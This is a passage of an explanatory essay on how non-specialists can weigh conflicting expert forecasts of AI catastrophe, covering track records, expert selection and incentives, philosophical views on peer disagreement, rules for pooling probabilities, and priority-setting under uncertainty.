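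These percentages depend heavily on how one calculates them. The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power. Progress on METR's time horizons was 66% of the pace in the chart the team originally published, but that chart contained an error. Compared with a typical one of the original model's forecasts that fit the scenario, the pace was 104%.

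The November result covers only one quantity, and it is one of the hardest to measure. In August, AI's contribution to software research was much further behind the scenario than most other measures, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting point. By November, a closely related measure was ahead of the scenario, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

The scenario also included predictions that were not about the pace of progress. In it, the leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project estimates that the lead was at most two months at the end of 2025. China merges its AI projects into one national effort in the scenario, but apparently had not done so by August 2026. Lifland and colleagues call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, though they suspect that they chose a poor measure of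 it.

The people who wrote the scenario did most of this grading. They published their errors in detail, but they also chose which measures to count. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, by someone with no connection to them, lists the evidence for and against each prediction, although it uses their grades as one of its reference points.

The record so far suggests that the authors understood the direction of AI progress well but expected it to be somewhat faster than it was. It provides little evidence for or against their most alarming claims, because the predictions that anyone can score today are mostly about revenue, computing power and test results, while the scenario's fully automated research and superintelligence come in 2027.

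### From short-range accuracy to long-range authority

The common argument that a group with a good record on short-range questions should be believed about the rest of the century depends on several assumptions. The evidence for those assumptions gets weaker as the questions reach further into the future.

A forecasting record helps in judging experts only if it reflects skill. This one partly does, because the tournament's participants did much better than the public. But 38 questions are a small sample, and two mechanical rules did at least as well as the typical participant.

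Forecasting skill also has to apply to AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on other subjects, and their 2022 forecasts about AI were less accurate than the experts'. But the experts' climate forecasts suggest that they may have done better on AI for the wrong reason.

An expert's accuracy also has to last for decades. An astronomer who predicts next year's eclipses correctly deserves trust about eclipses in 2130, because the same laws govern both. Nobody knows of any such connection between AI's score on a mathematics test and its effect on human survival. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a new generation of forecasting tournaments to address existential risks, but nobody would be alive to score a forecast of extinction after the event.

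More of the 2022 forecasts can be checked in 2030, which will at least test accuracy over eight years. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did. A forecaster who is right to doubt dramatic events therefore needs many uneventful years to show it, while a single dramatic event can ruin the record of one who was wrong to doubt it.

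Finally, track records can help a novice choose a side only if the most accurate people lean towards one. They did not in the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk was close to zero. Their estimates also varied widely. Among participants who gave a nonzero chance of extinction from AI by 2100, one in twenty put it below one in a million, and another one in twenty put it at 37% or more.

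The tournament's near-zero correlation rules out a strong link between measured accuracy and views on AI risk, but a weak one could still exist. Suppose a score on 38 questions has a correlation of 0.5 with a person's real forecasting skill, and real skill has a correlation of 0.2 with worrying less about AI. The tournament would then show a correlation of only about 0.1 between scores and worrying less, and 169 people are too few to distinguish that reliably from zero.

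The outcomes of near-term predictions are often better evidence about an expert's theory than about the expert. An expert's long-term view may depend on a claim that AI cannot do something, such as complete a long chain of mathematical reasoning. If AI then does it, that view loses support, even if the expert has a good record on other questions. A non-specialist can ask experts which events in the next two years would count against their view, and should be wary of anyone who cannot name one.

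### Who becomes an expert

People who study a danger for a living are usually more worried about it than other people, but they may have chosen the work because they were already worried. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think a disaster is likely. If 30% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others move into AI safety, the field will have 30 worried members and nine unworried ones. About 77% of safety researchers will then think a disaster is likely, compared with 7% of the researchers who stayed behind, even though nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

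Real groups show signs of this. Three-quarters of AI Digest's forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to beat people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 38% of researchers put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

Another example is the February 2026 survey from the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to publish their answers, the middle half of median dates for AGI ran from about 2032 to 2037. In AI Impacts' survey, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The safety leaders agreed with each other much more closely, though the two surveys used different definitions and took place more than two years apart. People who attend the same meetings and read the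 same forecasts may agree for that reason alone.

Their agreement also makes their forecasts look more certain than they are. In August 2026, Lifland's 80% range for AI that could replace a company's programmers ran from June 2027 to October 2070, according to Lifland and colleagues.

Researchers could separate selection from learning by following people who did not choose to study AI risk and seeing whether studying it changes their minds. The 2023 collaboration came close to this test. Its sceptics remained almost as sceptical after weeks of debate, which suggests that exposure alone does not make people worried, though the organisers had chosen people who were already firmly sceptical. Selection also affects the sceptical side, because people who think AI risk is nonsense seldom spend years reading about it. The most confident sceptics may therefore know the arguments least well.

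### What experts stand to gain

Funding can influence what researchers conclude. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may mainly fund studies of drugs that already look promising, so the difference does not prove that their researchers distorted anything. But a novice who knows only who funded a report should give a company-funded one less weight if it is favourable and more if it is unfavourable.

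AI companies gain investors, customers and recruits when people believe their systems are powerful, so OpenAI's report that its agents fail at most research tasks of four to eight hours deserves more weight than a boast would. Warnings of danger are harder to interpret because they suggest that a product is powerful but also invite regulation and lawsuits. A non-specialist therefore cannot tell which way to correct for the company's interests.

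Other experts have interests too. Safety organisations depend on donors who believe the danger is serious, and writers who make dramatic forecasts get more attention. An academic who has spent a career on a different approach to AI may lose grants, students and standing if simply building larger models works. Economists and superforecasters have reputations for sober judgement, which a false alarm could damage more than recognising a danger late along with everyone else. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because the experts they would ask for a second opinion share it.

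Guesses about experts' motives can also mislead. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%, although Redwood is a safety research group and the prediction would have suited safety researchers inclined to exaggerate. The analysis, which predates the advances of 2026, also gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction that others could test.

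An expert's interest in the answer is a reason to trust their word less, but it does not show that their argument is wrong. Goldman imagines a man with his eyes closed who hears someone describe the passing cars. If he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded, he no longer has a reason to rely on the description. But he can now see the cars for himself, and the description may still be correct. Similarly, if other people can check the steps of an expert's argument, they don't have to rely on the expert's word. Ignoring everyone with an interest in the answer would also leave hardly any AI experts to listen to.

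OpenAI profits from the fame of its mathematical results, but anyone can run the Lean version of its proof of the local smoothing conjecture through a proof checker, so the company's motives are irrelevant to whether the proof is correct. Motives matter much more when outsiders cannot see the evidence. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic have to rely on METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, so METR's social ties to AI companies are a fair reason for caution, though they are not evidence that progress at Anthropic has not sped up.

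## How to combine the views of experts who disagree

After checking experts' records, arguments and interests, a non-specialist may still trust two of them about equally and find their answers far apart. Philosophers have studied a simpler case, in which two equally able people reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Philosophers disagree about what the two people should do, but the arguments on each side help an outsider interpret conflicting estimates of AI risk.

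### Two diners and one bill

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, calls two people epistemic peers on a question if they know the relevant evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, instead says you count someone as a peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed.

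Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the standard example. Five people agree to split a dinner bill evenly, with a 20% tip. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times before, and each was right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is unusually tired, and neither has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the first diner should now regard $43 and $45 as about equally likely.

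Elga and Christensen both defend the equal weight view, which is that a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Elga supposes that the first diner could reasonably be 70% sure of being right in every such dispute. After 100 disputes, that diner would expect to have been right in about 70 and would conclude that they were the better calculator. Elga considers it absurd to reach that conclusion without having checked any of the answers.

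In his 2006 paper, Kelly defends the steadfast view that a person who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their belief after learning that a peer disagrees. His main objection to the equal weight view, which he develops in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011), is that it makes the evidence irrelevant once two people compare conclusions. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one person misreads it as 70% and the other as 90%. Under the equal weight view, both should settle on 80%, even though the evidence still supports 30%.

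Christensen replies that people who misjudge evidence usually cannot tell. If 17 companions, all experts at mental arithmetic, agreed on $45, it would be irrational to remain certain of $43, even if $43 were correct. He compares this with a doctor who learns that they have taken a drug that makes 99% of people miscalculate doses. The doctor should ask someone to check the prescription, even if it later turns out that the drug did not affect them.

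This is also the main objection to the steadfast view, and Kelly accepts much of it in his later paper. He argues for what he calls the total evidence view, that a person should weigh a peer's opinion together with the original evidence. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less confident if every colleague independently rejects it, but the proof is still evidence. Kelly's view also explains why a diner can ignore a friend who says that each person owes $450, more than the whole bill. Christensen agrees that the diner can ignore the friend, but he argues that this is because comparing a share with the total is more reliable than mental arithmetic, whoever does it, and the friend has probably not made the comparison.

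The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. Kelly accepts that the independent opinions of enough peers can outweigh the original evidence, and Christensen accepts that a person can sometimes dismiss a peer's answer. They still disagree about ordinary disputes between two people. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, a reply to Kelly, argues that a view close to equal weight must be correct.

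### Why a novice is in a different position

A non-specialist is more like someone at the next table who overhears both totals but can't see the bill and has no calculation of their own to defend. AI experts are the non-specialist's superiors on the subject rather than peers, because they know more of the evidence and assess it better. Kelly's steadfast view justifies holding firm for people who have assessed the evidence correctly, so it doesn't support someone who has only read a summary and found one side more appealing.

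It is easy to defer to a single expert. Elga adopts his weather forecaster's probability of rain as his own, so if she gives 60%, he does too. If he knows something she doesn't, such as that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew it. But if a second, equally good forecaster gives 20%, he cannot follow this rule, because he cannot hold both probabilities.

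The equal weight view's appeal to symmetry still applies here. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis (2017) imagines an outsider, Oliver, who hears that two equally good judges have examined a tree. Adam gives an 80% probability that it is an oak, and Beatrice gives 40%. Oliver knows nothing else, so Lewis thinks he should answer 60%. Kelly could accept this, because he agrees that someone who knows only what a group of equally reliable people think should weigh their opinions equally.

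A non-specialist who has a reason to trust one expert more can give that expert's view extra weight, but Christensen argues that the reason must not depend on the disputed question. A better forecasting record is an acceptable reason, but thinking that AI takeover sounds like science fiction is not, because the experts disagree about whether the fear is realistic.

Part of Kelly's view also applies, because evidence that a non-specialist can check, such as a machine-checked proof, may outweigh what experts say. But there are few such checks for estimates of AI risk.

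Critics of the equal weight view complain that it would make people give up nearly all their opinions on controversial subjects. Elga replies that people seldom regard their opponents as peers on such subjects. Someone who thinks abortion is permissible may believe that an opponent is also wrong about souls, rights and the care of dying infants, and may therefore expect them to be wrong about abortion too. An AI sceptic and a safety researcher could use the same reasoning to discount each other. A non-specialist has no settled views on the related questions, so they cannot use this reasoning to discount either expert and should usually be less certain than both.

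### What Aumann's theorem requires

Under Aumann's 1976 theorem, people who start with the same priors and update them by Bayes' rule must give an event the same probability once their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means everyone knows these probabilities, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if people have different evidence and don't share it.

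Suppose two doctors both start with a 50% probability that a patient has a disease, and each runs a different test. The first doctor's result is three times as likely if the patient has the disease as if not, which raises that doctor's probability to 75%. The second doctor's result is half as likely if the patient has the disease as if not, which lowers that doctor's probability to 33%. When they share these figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, because each knows the other started at 50%. If the tests are independent, the combined odds are 3 × ½, or 1.5 to 1, and both doctors should move to 60%.

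Sometimes both doctors should move to an estimate higher or lower than either of them started with. If both had announced 75%, the combined odds would have been 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, and both should have moved to 90%, whereas averaging would have left them at 75%. Averaging works well when experts have interpreted much the same evidence differently, but it wastes information when each expert has separate evidence.

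Common priors is the condition that AI experts clearly don't meet. Kelly explains that it in effect requires people to agree in advance about what any piece of evidence would show. The forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, for example, disagreed about what very fast economic growth would show.

This makes an expert's number harder to interpret. An estimate of 0.12% might come from reassuring evidence or from a very low starting point. A listener who doesn't know which can't do what the doctors did and work backwards from the estimate to the evidence, so they have to combine the estimates another way.

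### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. In the 2023 collaboration, the median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The calculations below treat each median as one expert's view and weight the two equally.

The simplest rule takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

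(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

Another rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832. The square root of 4 × 832 is about 58, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 58, a probability of about 1.7%.

The two answers differ by a factor of six, even though both place the same trust in each expert. Giving the sceptic twice as much weight as the concerned expert would lower the arithmetic mean only from 10% to 6.7%. So even a non-specialist who decides carefully whom to trust can get an answer that depends mostly on the choice of formula.

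The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one expert is right about the world and each is equally likely to be the one. In that case, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a novice who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and does not know which to trust. The arithmetic mean gives 5.5% and the geometric rule gives 3.2%.

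The geometric mean of odds suits experts who are trying to measure the same thing and are as likely to make the odds ten times too high as ten times too low. Its supporters also point out that it gives the same result whether one pools the estimates before or after revising them for new evidence. Suppose both experts accept that a discovery is ten times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. The concerned expert moves from 20% to 71%, and the sceptic from 0.12% to 1.2%. The geometric mean of odds gives 15% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 36% if one revises the estimates first, but 53% if one averages them first, to 10%, and then revises the result.

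Defenders of the arithmetic mean can correctly reply that the inconsistency comes from leaving the experts' weights unchanged. The concerned expert considered the discovery much more likely than the sceptic did, so the discovery should increase a listener's trust in that expert. If the listener raises the concerned expert's weight from 50% to 73%, as Bayes' rule requires, the mean of the revised estimates is also 53%.

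Very low estimates affect the two rules differently. Suppose the sceptic had answered one in a billion.

| Rule | 20% and 0.12% | 20% and one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.0016% |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes, while the geometric result becomes about a thousand times smaller. An answer of exactly zero would make the geometric result zero, whatever everyone else thought. This sensitivity to tiny estimates is worrying in forecasts of extinction, because few people can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion. But the arithmetic mean lets one alarmed expert dominate a group of calm ones. In tests on large sets of past forecasts, the geometric mean of odds has tended to do better than the arithmetic mean or the median, though those tests used questions with known answers, unlike forecasts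 of extinction.

For the dispute about AI catastrophe, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice. The sceptics and the concerned group start from different assumptions about how the world works, so their estimates do not look like two imprecise measurements of one quantity. The arithmetic mean also makes the non-specialist's own judgement easy to see, because the result is nearly proportional to the weight they give the concerned expert. A weight of 50% gives 10%, and a weight of 25% gives about 5%. Matching the 1.7% from the geometric rule would require a weight of only 8%, and a non-specialist who prefers that figure should be able to say why the concerned expert deserves so little trust. The geometric rule is easier to defend within each camp, where people share more assumptions.

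Medians have a different weakness. They limit the effect of a few extreme answers, but they can hide a split between two camps. Of the 22 forecasters in the collaboration, the 11 sceptics all ended at or below 2%, and the 11 concerned participants all ended at or above 2.4%. The median of the whole group was therefore about 2.2%, far from the typical view in either camp. One more sceptic would have moved the median to 2%, the most worried sceptic's forecast, and one more concerned participant would have moved it to 2.4%. Either way, the median would have been the same whether the rest of the concerned group said 3% or 90%.

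Lewis observes that when experts form separate clusters, positions in between become less plausible. A pooled estimate of 10% can still be valid, because the figure expresses uncertainty about which camp is right. But a report that gives only the pooled figure makes the experts appear to agree on a moderate risk, so it should also give each camp's estimate.

### Ten experts or one

Suppose a non-specialist thinks yes and no are equally likely answers to a question, and then ten experts all say yes. Each expert is right 60% of the time on such questions, so an expert is 1.5 times as likely to say yes if the answer is yes as if it is no. If the experts reached their views independently, each yes multiplies the odds by 1.5, and all ten together raise them to about 58 to 1. The table shows what happens if some of the experts copied others.

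| How the ten experts reached their view | Separate judgements | Probability that the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Each worked alone | 10 | 98% |
| Two worked alone, and four people copied each of them | 2 | 69% |
| One worked alone, and nine people copied that person | 1 | 60% |

Copying doesn't necessarily make people less reliable. Kelly points out that students may be right more often if they believe a better-informed teacher than if they judge for themselves. But like the followers of Goldman's guru, the students add no evidence beyond their teacher's opinion. Kelly cites an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who had studied philosophy at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it, and he could not believe this was a coincidence.

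Most experts influence each other to some extent, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten estimates is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones, and adding more experts of the same kind barely helps.

AI researchers read the same papers and often rely on the same few measurements, such as METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. If that estimate is wrong, forecasts based on it will tend to be wrong in the same direction. A non-specialist will learn more by counting the separate pieces of evidence behind a view than by counting the people who hold it. One opinion from someone with different training and data can be more informative than five from people who work together.

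### The case for strong modesty

Lewis takes the equal weight view much further. He argues that on almost any question, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally good judge. In his view, they should believe what an idealised consensus of experts would support, even when their own reasoning leads them to a different conclusion.

Lewis's case is partly statistical. If many people guess how many sweets are in a jar and their errors are independent, the average guess is usually closer than most individual ones. With ten people, the typical error of the average is about a third of an individual's, and with 100 it is a tenth. Experts also have better information than outsiders. Lewis argues that an amateur who knows the experts' view gains nothing by adding their own, just as someone who can read an atomic clock gains nothing from a sundial.

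Lewis also asks people who dismiss experts as biased, or who point to their past mistakes, "How are you better?" The superforecasters of 2022 badly underestimated AI progress, but a reader who has noticed their mistake might not have done any better.

Lewis advises finding the relevant experts and believing them if they agree. If they disagree, he recommends having little confidence in any answer. Deciding which experts are relevant is hard. Lewis describes someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether bombs many times more powerful than existing ones are possible. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. Choosing the physicists requires some understanding of the question, and deferring to experts was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary. AI raises the same difficulty, because machine learning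 researchers, economists and superforecasters can all claim some of the relevant knowledge.

One objection to strong modesty is that it makes people throw away evidence that only they have. Lewis replies that someone with private evidence should predict how far it would move the experts if they saw it, and adopt the view the experts would then hold. The best test is to publish the evidence. If the experts barely change their views, it was probably weaker than it seemed. This approach works well for an amateur with a clever argument but badly for an employee who has used an unreleased model and isn't allowed to describe it. The employee can only guess how outside experts would react, and those experts may be missing the most important fact.

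A second objection is that if everybody defers, nobody looks for new evidence, and the consensus stops improving. A reader's comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each person's guess mixes their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more they rely on that average, the more slowly it approaches the true weight. If everyone after the first person bases 90% of their guess on the earlier average, the first person's observation accounts for 82% of the average of ten guesses, compared with 10% if nobody deferred.

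Modesty also faces a problem when applied to itself. Lewis admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently stop being modest. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concludes that this refutes any view that tells people to give ground in every dispute, but not one that exempts disputes about disagreement itself. Lewis makes the same exception and concedes that it is inelegant.

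Strong modesty seems about right for a non-specialist's estimate of AI risk, because most non-specialists have no private evidence about it. It is less suitable for researchers. Christensen suggests that some kinds of inquiry may go best when each investigator is more confident in a favourite theory than is rational.

### Two numbers instead of one

Lewis's solution to the community problem is for people to keep two probabilities. One is their own impression, which is how likely something seems to them from the arguments and evidence they have assessed. The other is their all-things-considered belief, which also takes account of what other people think. A researcher might say, "My impression is 2%, but since many capable people disagree with me, my all-things-considered belief is 7%." The researcher can keep developing the case for 2% while basing personal decisions on 7%.

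Lewis finds a similar attitude in the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks economists should reach their own conclusions about how the economy works, independently of the consensus. But Sumner also says an economist who became dictator should carry out the policy the profession favours.

Keeping the numbers separate also prevents double counting. Suppose Charlie joins Adam and Beatrice at the tree and, like Beatrice, has an impression of 40%. The average of the three impressions is 53%. But suppose Beatrice has already heard Adam's 80% and announces 60%, the midpoint between his view and hers. If Charlie mistakes that for her impression and averages 80%, 60% and his own 40%, he gets 60%, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times.

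When a survey asks for a single probability of catastrophe, some experts may report what they concluded from the arguments, while others may report an estimate they have already moved towards their colleagues'. A non-specialist who can question experts directly should ask each for both numbers and pool only the first kind, the experts' own impressions. If an expert's two numbers are far apart, the expert knows of people worth listening to who disagree, and the non-specialist can ask who they are.

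## Setting priorities while experts disagree

Nobody can set priorities from a pooled probability alone. Cancer is certain to kill millions of people next year, yet an extra donation may do more good elsewhere because so much money already goes to cancer research. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, breaks down the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

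good done per dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

Scale is the problem's importance. Solvability is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar would increase those resources.

Suppose that solving a problem would do a million units of good, that doubling the money spent on it would solve 10% of it, and that people now spend $100 million a year on it. An extra $1 million would raise spending by 1%, solve about 0.1% of the problem and do 1,000 units of good. If people already spent $10 billion a year, the same $1 million would do only 10 units of good. Spending on real problems varies just as widely. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million.

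Personal fit matters too, because the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. A gifted virologist may do more good working on pandemics than on AI, even if AI is the more pressing problem for most people.

### When disagreement changes the decision

Experts A and B are assessing the same AI safety project. The two risk estimates below are the medians from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and the other numbers are invented.

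| | Risk of catastrophe | Share of that risk the project removes | Benefit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Expert B | 0.12% | 0.1% | 0.00012 |
| Average | 10.06% | 0.55% | 0.10 |

A donor who trusts both experts equally should use the average of their two benefits, about 0.10 percentage points. Multiplying the average risk by the average share gives only 0.055 points, because it treats each expert's two beliefs as unrelated. This is the same as averaging four cases, including two that neither expert believes: A's risk with B's share (0.02 points) and B's risk with A's share (0.0012 points). In practice, the beliefs tend to go together. If A is right that AI systems easily acquire dangerous goals, A is probably also right about how much a project to detect those goals would achieve.

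The shortcut can also overestimate the benefit. Some people are very worried because they think the problem is almost impossible to solve. If A thought the project would remove 0.1% of the risk and B thought 1%, the average benefit would be 0.011 points, but multiplying the averages would still give 0.055, five times too much.

Now suppose the donor could instead fund a pandemic project that both experts agree would cut the risk of an equally bad catastrophe by 0.07 points. The AI project is better according to the original table, but a donor using the shortcut would have chosen the pandemic project. The donor should switch to the pandemic project only if their trust in A falls below 35%, because 35% of 0.2 is 0.07.

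If the pandemic project were worth 0.3 points, both experts would prefer it, and if it were worth 0.0001, both would prefer the AI project. In those cases the donor doesn't need to know who is right. The disagreement changes the decision only when the alternative's value falls between the two experts' estimates of the AI project's benefit. A's estimate is about 1,700 times B's, so many alternatives will fall in that range.

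### The argument from expected value

To find an action's expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The usual argument for giving AI risk priority has five premises:

1. There is a real chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in the coming decades.
2. The catastrophe would be enormously bad, because it would kill billions of people or prevent future generations from existing.
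3. Extra work now would make it less likely.
4. Few people do this work, so an extra person or dollar achieves more here than elsewhere.
5. People should choose the action with the highest expected value.

The argument can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, who would otherwise live another 40 years on average. By expert B's estimates, the project would then save 384,000 years of life in expectation. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) cites an estimate that a leading malaria charity saves a year of life for about $100. If the AI project costs $10 million, it saves a year for $26 even by B's estimates, so both experts should prefer it to the charity. If it costs $100 million, it saves a year for $260 by B's estimates and 16 cents by A's, so only A should prefer it.

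The third premise is the weakest, because nobody has measured how much any project reduces the risk. B's 0.1% is a guess, and if the true figure is zero, the project is worthless however large the risk is.

### Tiny chances of vast rewards

The fifth premise leads to strange results when a tiny probability is combined with enormous stakes. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses because he finds larger promises less credible. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that this is true and that he would keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days minus the one Pascal gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

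A version of Pascal's mugging without magic is harder to dismiss. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future, which everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting. Some replies question the calculation. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value. Pascal could also object that keeping the wallet might bring an equally vast reward.

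Work on AI risk is very different from the mugging if experts' estimates are anywhere near right. Even by B's figures, the project has about a 1 in 830,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is 12 billion times the chance Pascal gave the mugger. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks with voting, which people consider reasonable even though one vote is unlikely to decide an election. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration did not treat small risks as negligible, and one called even a 1% risk high.

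The objection is much stronger against anyone who would prioritize AI however small the probability, on the grounds that the future could contain trillions of people. The comparison with the malaria charity avoids that problem by counting only people alive today.

### Effects nobody can foresee

An action's later effects can be far larger than the intended ones. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly alters other people's journeys and therefore which children they conceive, and one result might be an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But walking on might have the same result, and we have no reason to think it more likely in one case than the other. Greaves therefore argues that these possibilities cancel out in a calculation of expected value.

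In harder cases, we have specific reasons to think an action's long-run effects will be good and specific reasons to think they will be bad, with no clear way to weigh them. Malaria nets, for example, save children and so affect population size, which could be good or bad for everyone else. Greaves also mentions a worry that governments may provide fewer health services when outsiders pay for them.

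AI safety work can backfire in similar ways. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* raises the question of whether Karnofsky regrets the $30 million his foundation, Open Philanthropy, granted to OpenAI. The money may have given cautious people some influence over the company, or it may have helped start a race.

Suppose expert A thinks the project has a 60% chance of removing 1% of the risk and a 40% chance of adding 1%. The expected benefit drops from 0.2 percentage points to 0.04, which is less than the pandemic project's 0.07. If A thought the project was more likely to backfire than to succeed, A would have a stronger reason than B to oppose it, because a 1% relative increase in a 20% risk is far worse than the same relative increase in a 0.12% risk. The higher people think the risk of catastrophe is, the more careful they should be about what they fund.

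Greaves doubts that this kind of uncertainty is special. Choosing a degree course or a tax policy also involves conflicting considerations that nobody knows how to weigh, and most people use their judgement and accept the result. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between easy and hard cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. Even so, cluelessness is a better argument for choosing projects that people can monitor, and stop if they turn out badly, than for doing nothing, because doing nothing also has effects that nobody can foresee.

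### Harms that are already happening

Some critics object that speculation about catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. AI already helps criminals deceive victims, for example. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022, though AI was responsible for only some of those losses. The median expert on the institute's LEAP panel expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Another advantage of working on such harms is that the results soon become visible, whereas people trying to prevent a catastrophe may never learn whether they helped.

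Some work reduces both present harms and possible future ones. LEAP's forecasters most often expected a major AI disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Better computer security would reduce fraud today and make it harder for a dangerous AI system to seize resources later. But it wouldn't fix problems such as biased hiring software, which compete with future risks for money and attention. There, the person deciding has to compare how much good an extra dollar would do for each cause, and sometimes it will do more against present harms.

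### Four ways to choose

The simplest policy is to put everything into the option with the highest expected value, based on the best estimates. If those estimates are sound, this does the most good on average. But a small change in trust can reverse the choice completely, as it does at 35% in the donor's example.

While helping to run Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky proposed a different policy, worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that seems highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. He begins with the case against the policy. By his figures, campaigns to free hens from cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the malaria charity if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, and no good if hens do not matter. Even a 1% chance that the higher figure is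 right would make the campaigns 100 times as good in expectation, which suggests giving them all the money.

Karnofsky's answer depends on diminishing returns. He guessed that in fields such as AI risk, beyond a certain point, giving ten times as much money would do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a grant does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the others. Ten grants to the best would do 10 units of good, while one grant to each would do 14. Karnofsky accepts that this argument fails if one worldview is better by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

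He also argues from fairness. If people with different values made an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich, they might well decide that whoever got the money should spend some of it on what the others care about most. Assuming the same diminishing returns, the rich person would lose at most half of what they could have achieved, and everyone else would gain a great deal.

Another policy is to make a robust choice, one that does tolerably well under every credible view. People with opposite expectations can often agree on such a choice. But hardly any plan does well under every view that someone holds, so somebody has to decide which views are credible.

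The last policy is to keep options open by preferring steps that one can reverse or build on later. Economists call the benefit of this flexibility option value, and it can justify giving up some other benefits.

### A student

Suppose a student is choosing between the plans below. The scores are invented and measure how much good each plan would do.

| Plan | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | None until the 2040s |
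|---|---|---|
| Leave university now for AI safety work | 10 | 2 |
| Finish the degree, then train for years as a specialist | 0 | 12 |
| Finish the degree while doing safety projects | 6 | 8 |

A student who acts on their best estimate should leave their degree if they think an early explosion is more than 60% likely, and plan for long training as a specialist if they think it is less than 40% likely. Between 40% and 60%, it is best to finish the degree while doing safety projects. Erdil's estimate of 10–20% therefore supports long training.

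Combining them is also the robust choice, because it falls 4 points short of the best plan in either case, while each of the other plans could fall 10 points short. One person can't easily split a career between worldviews, but a group of students can divide the work according to what suits each of them.

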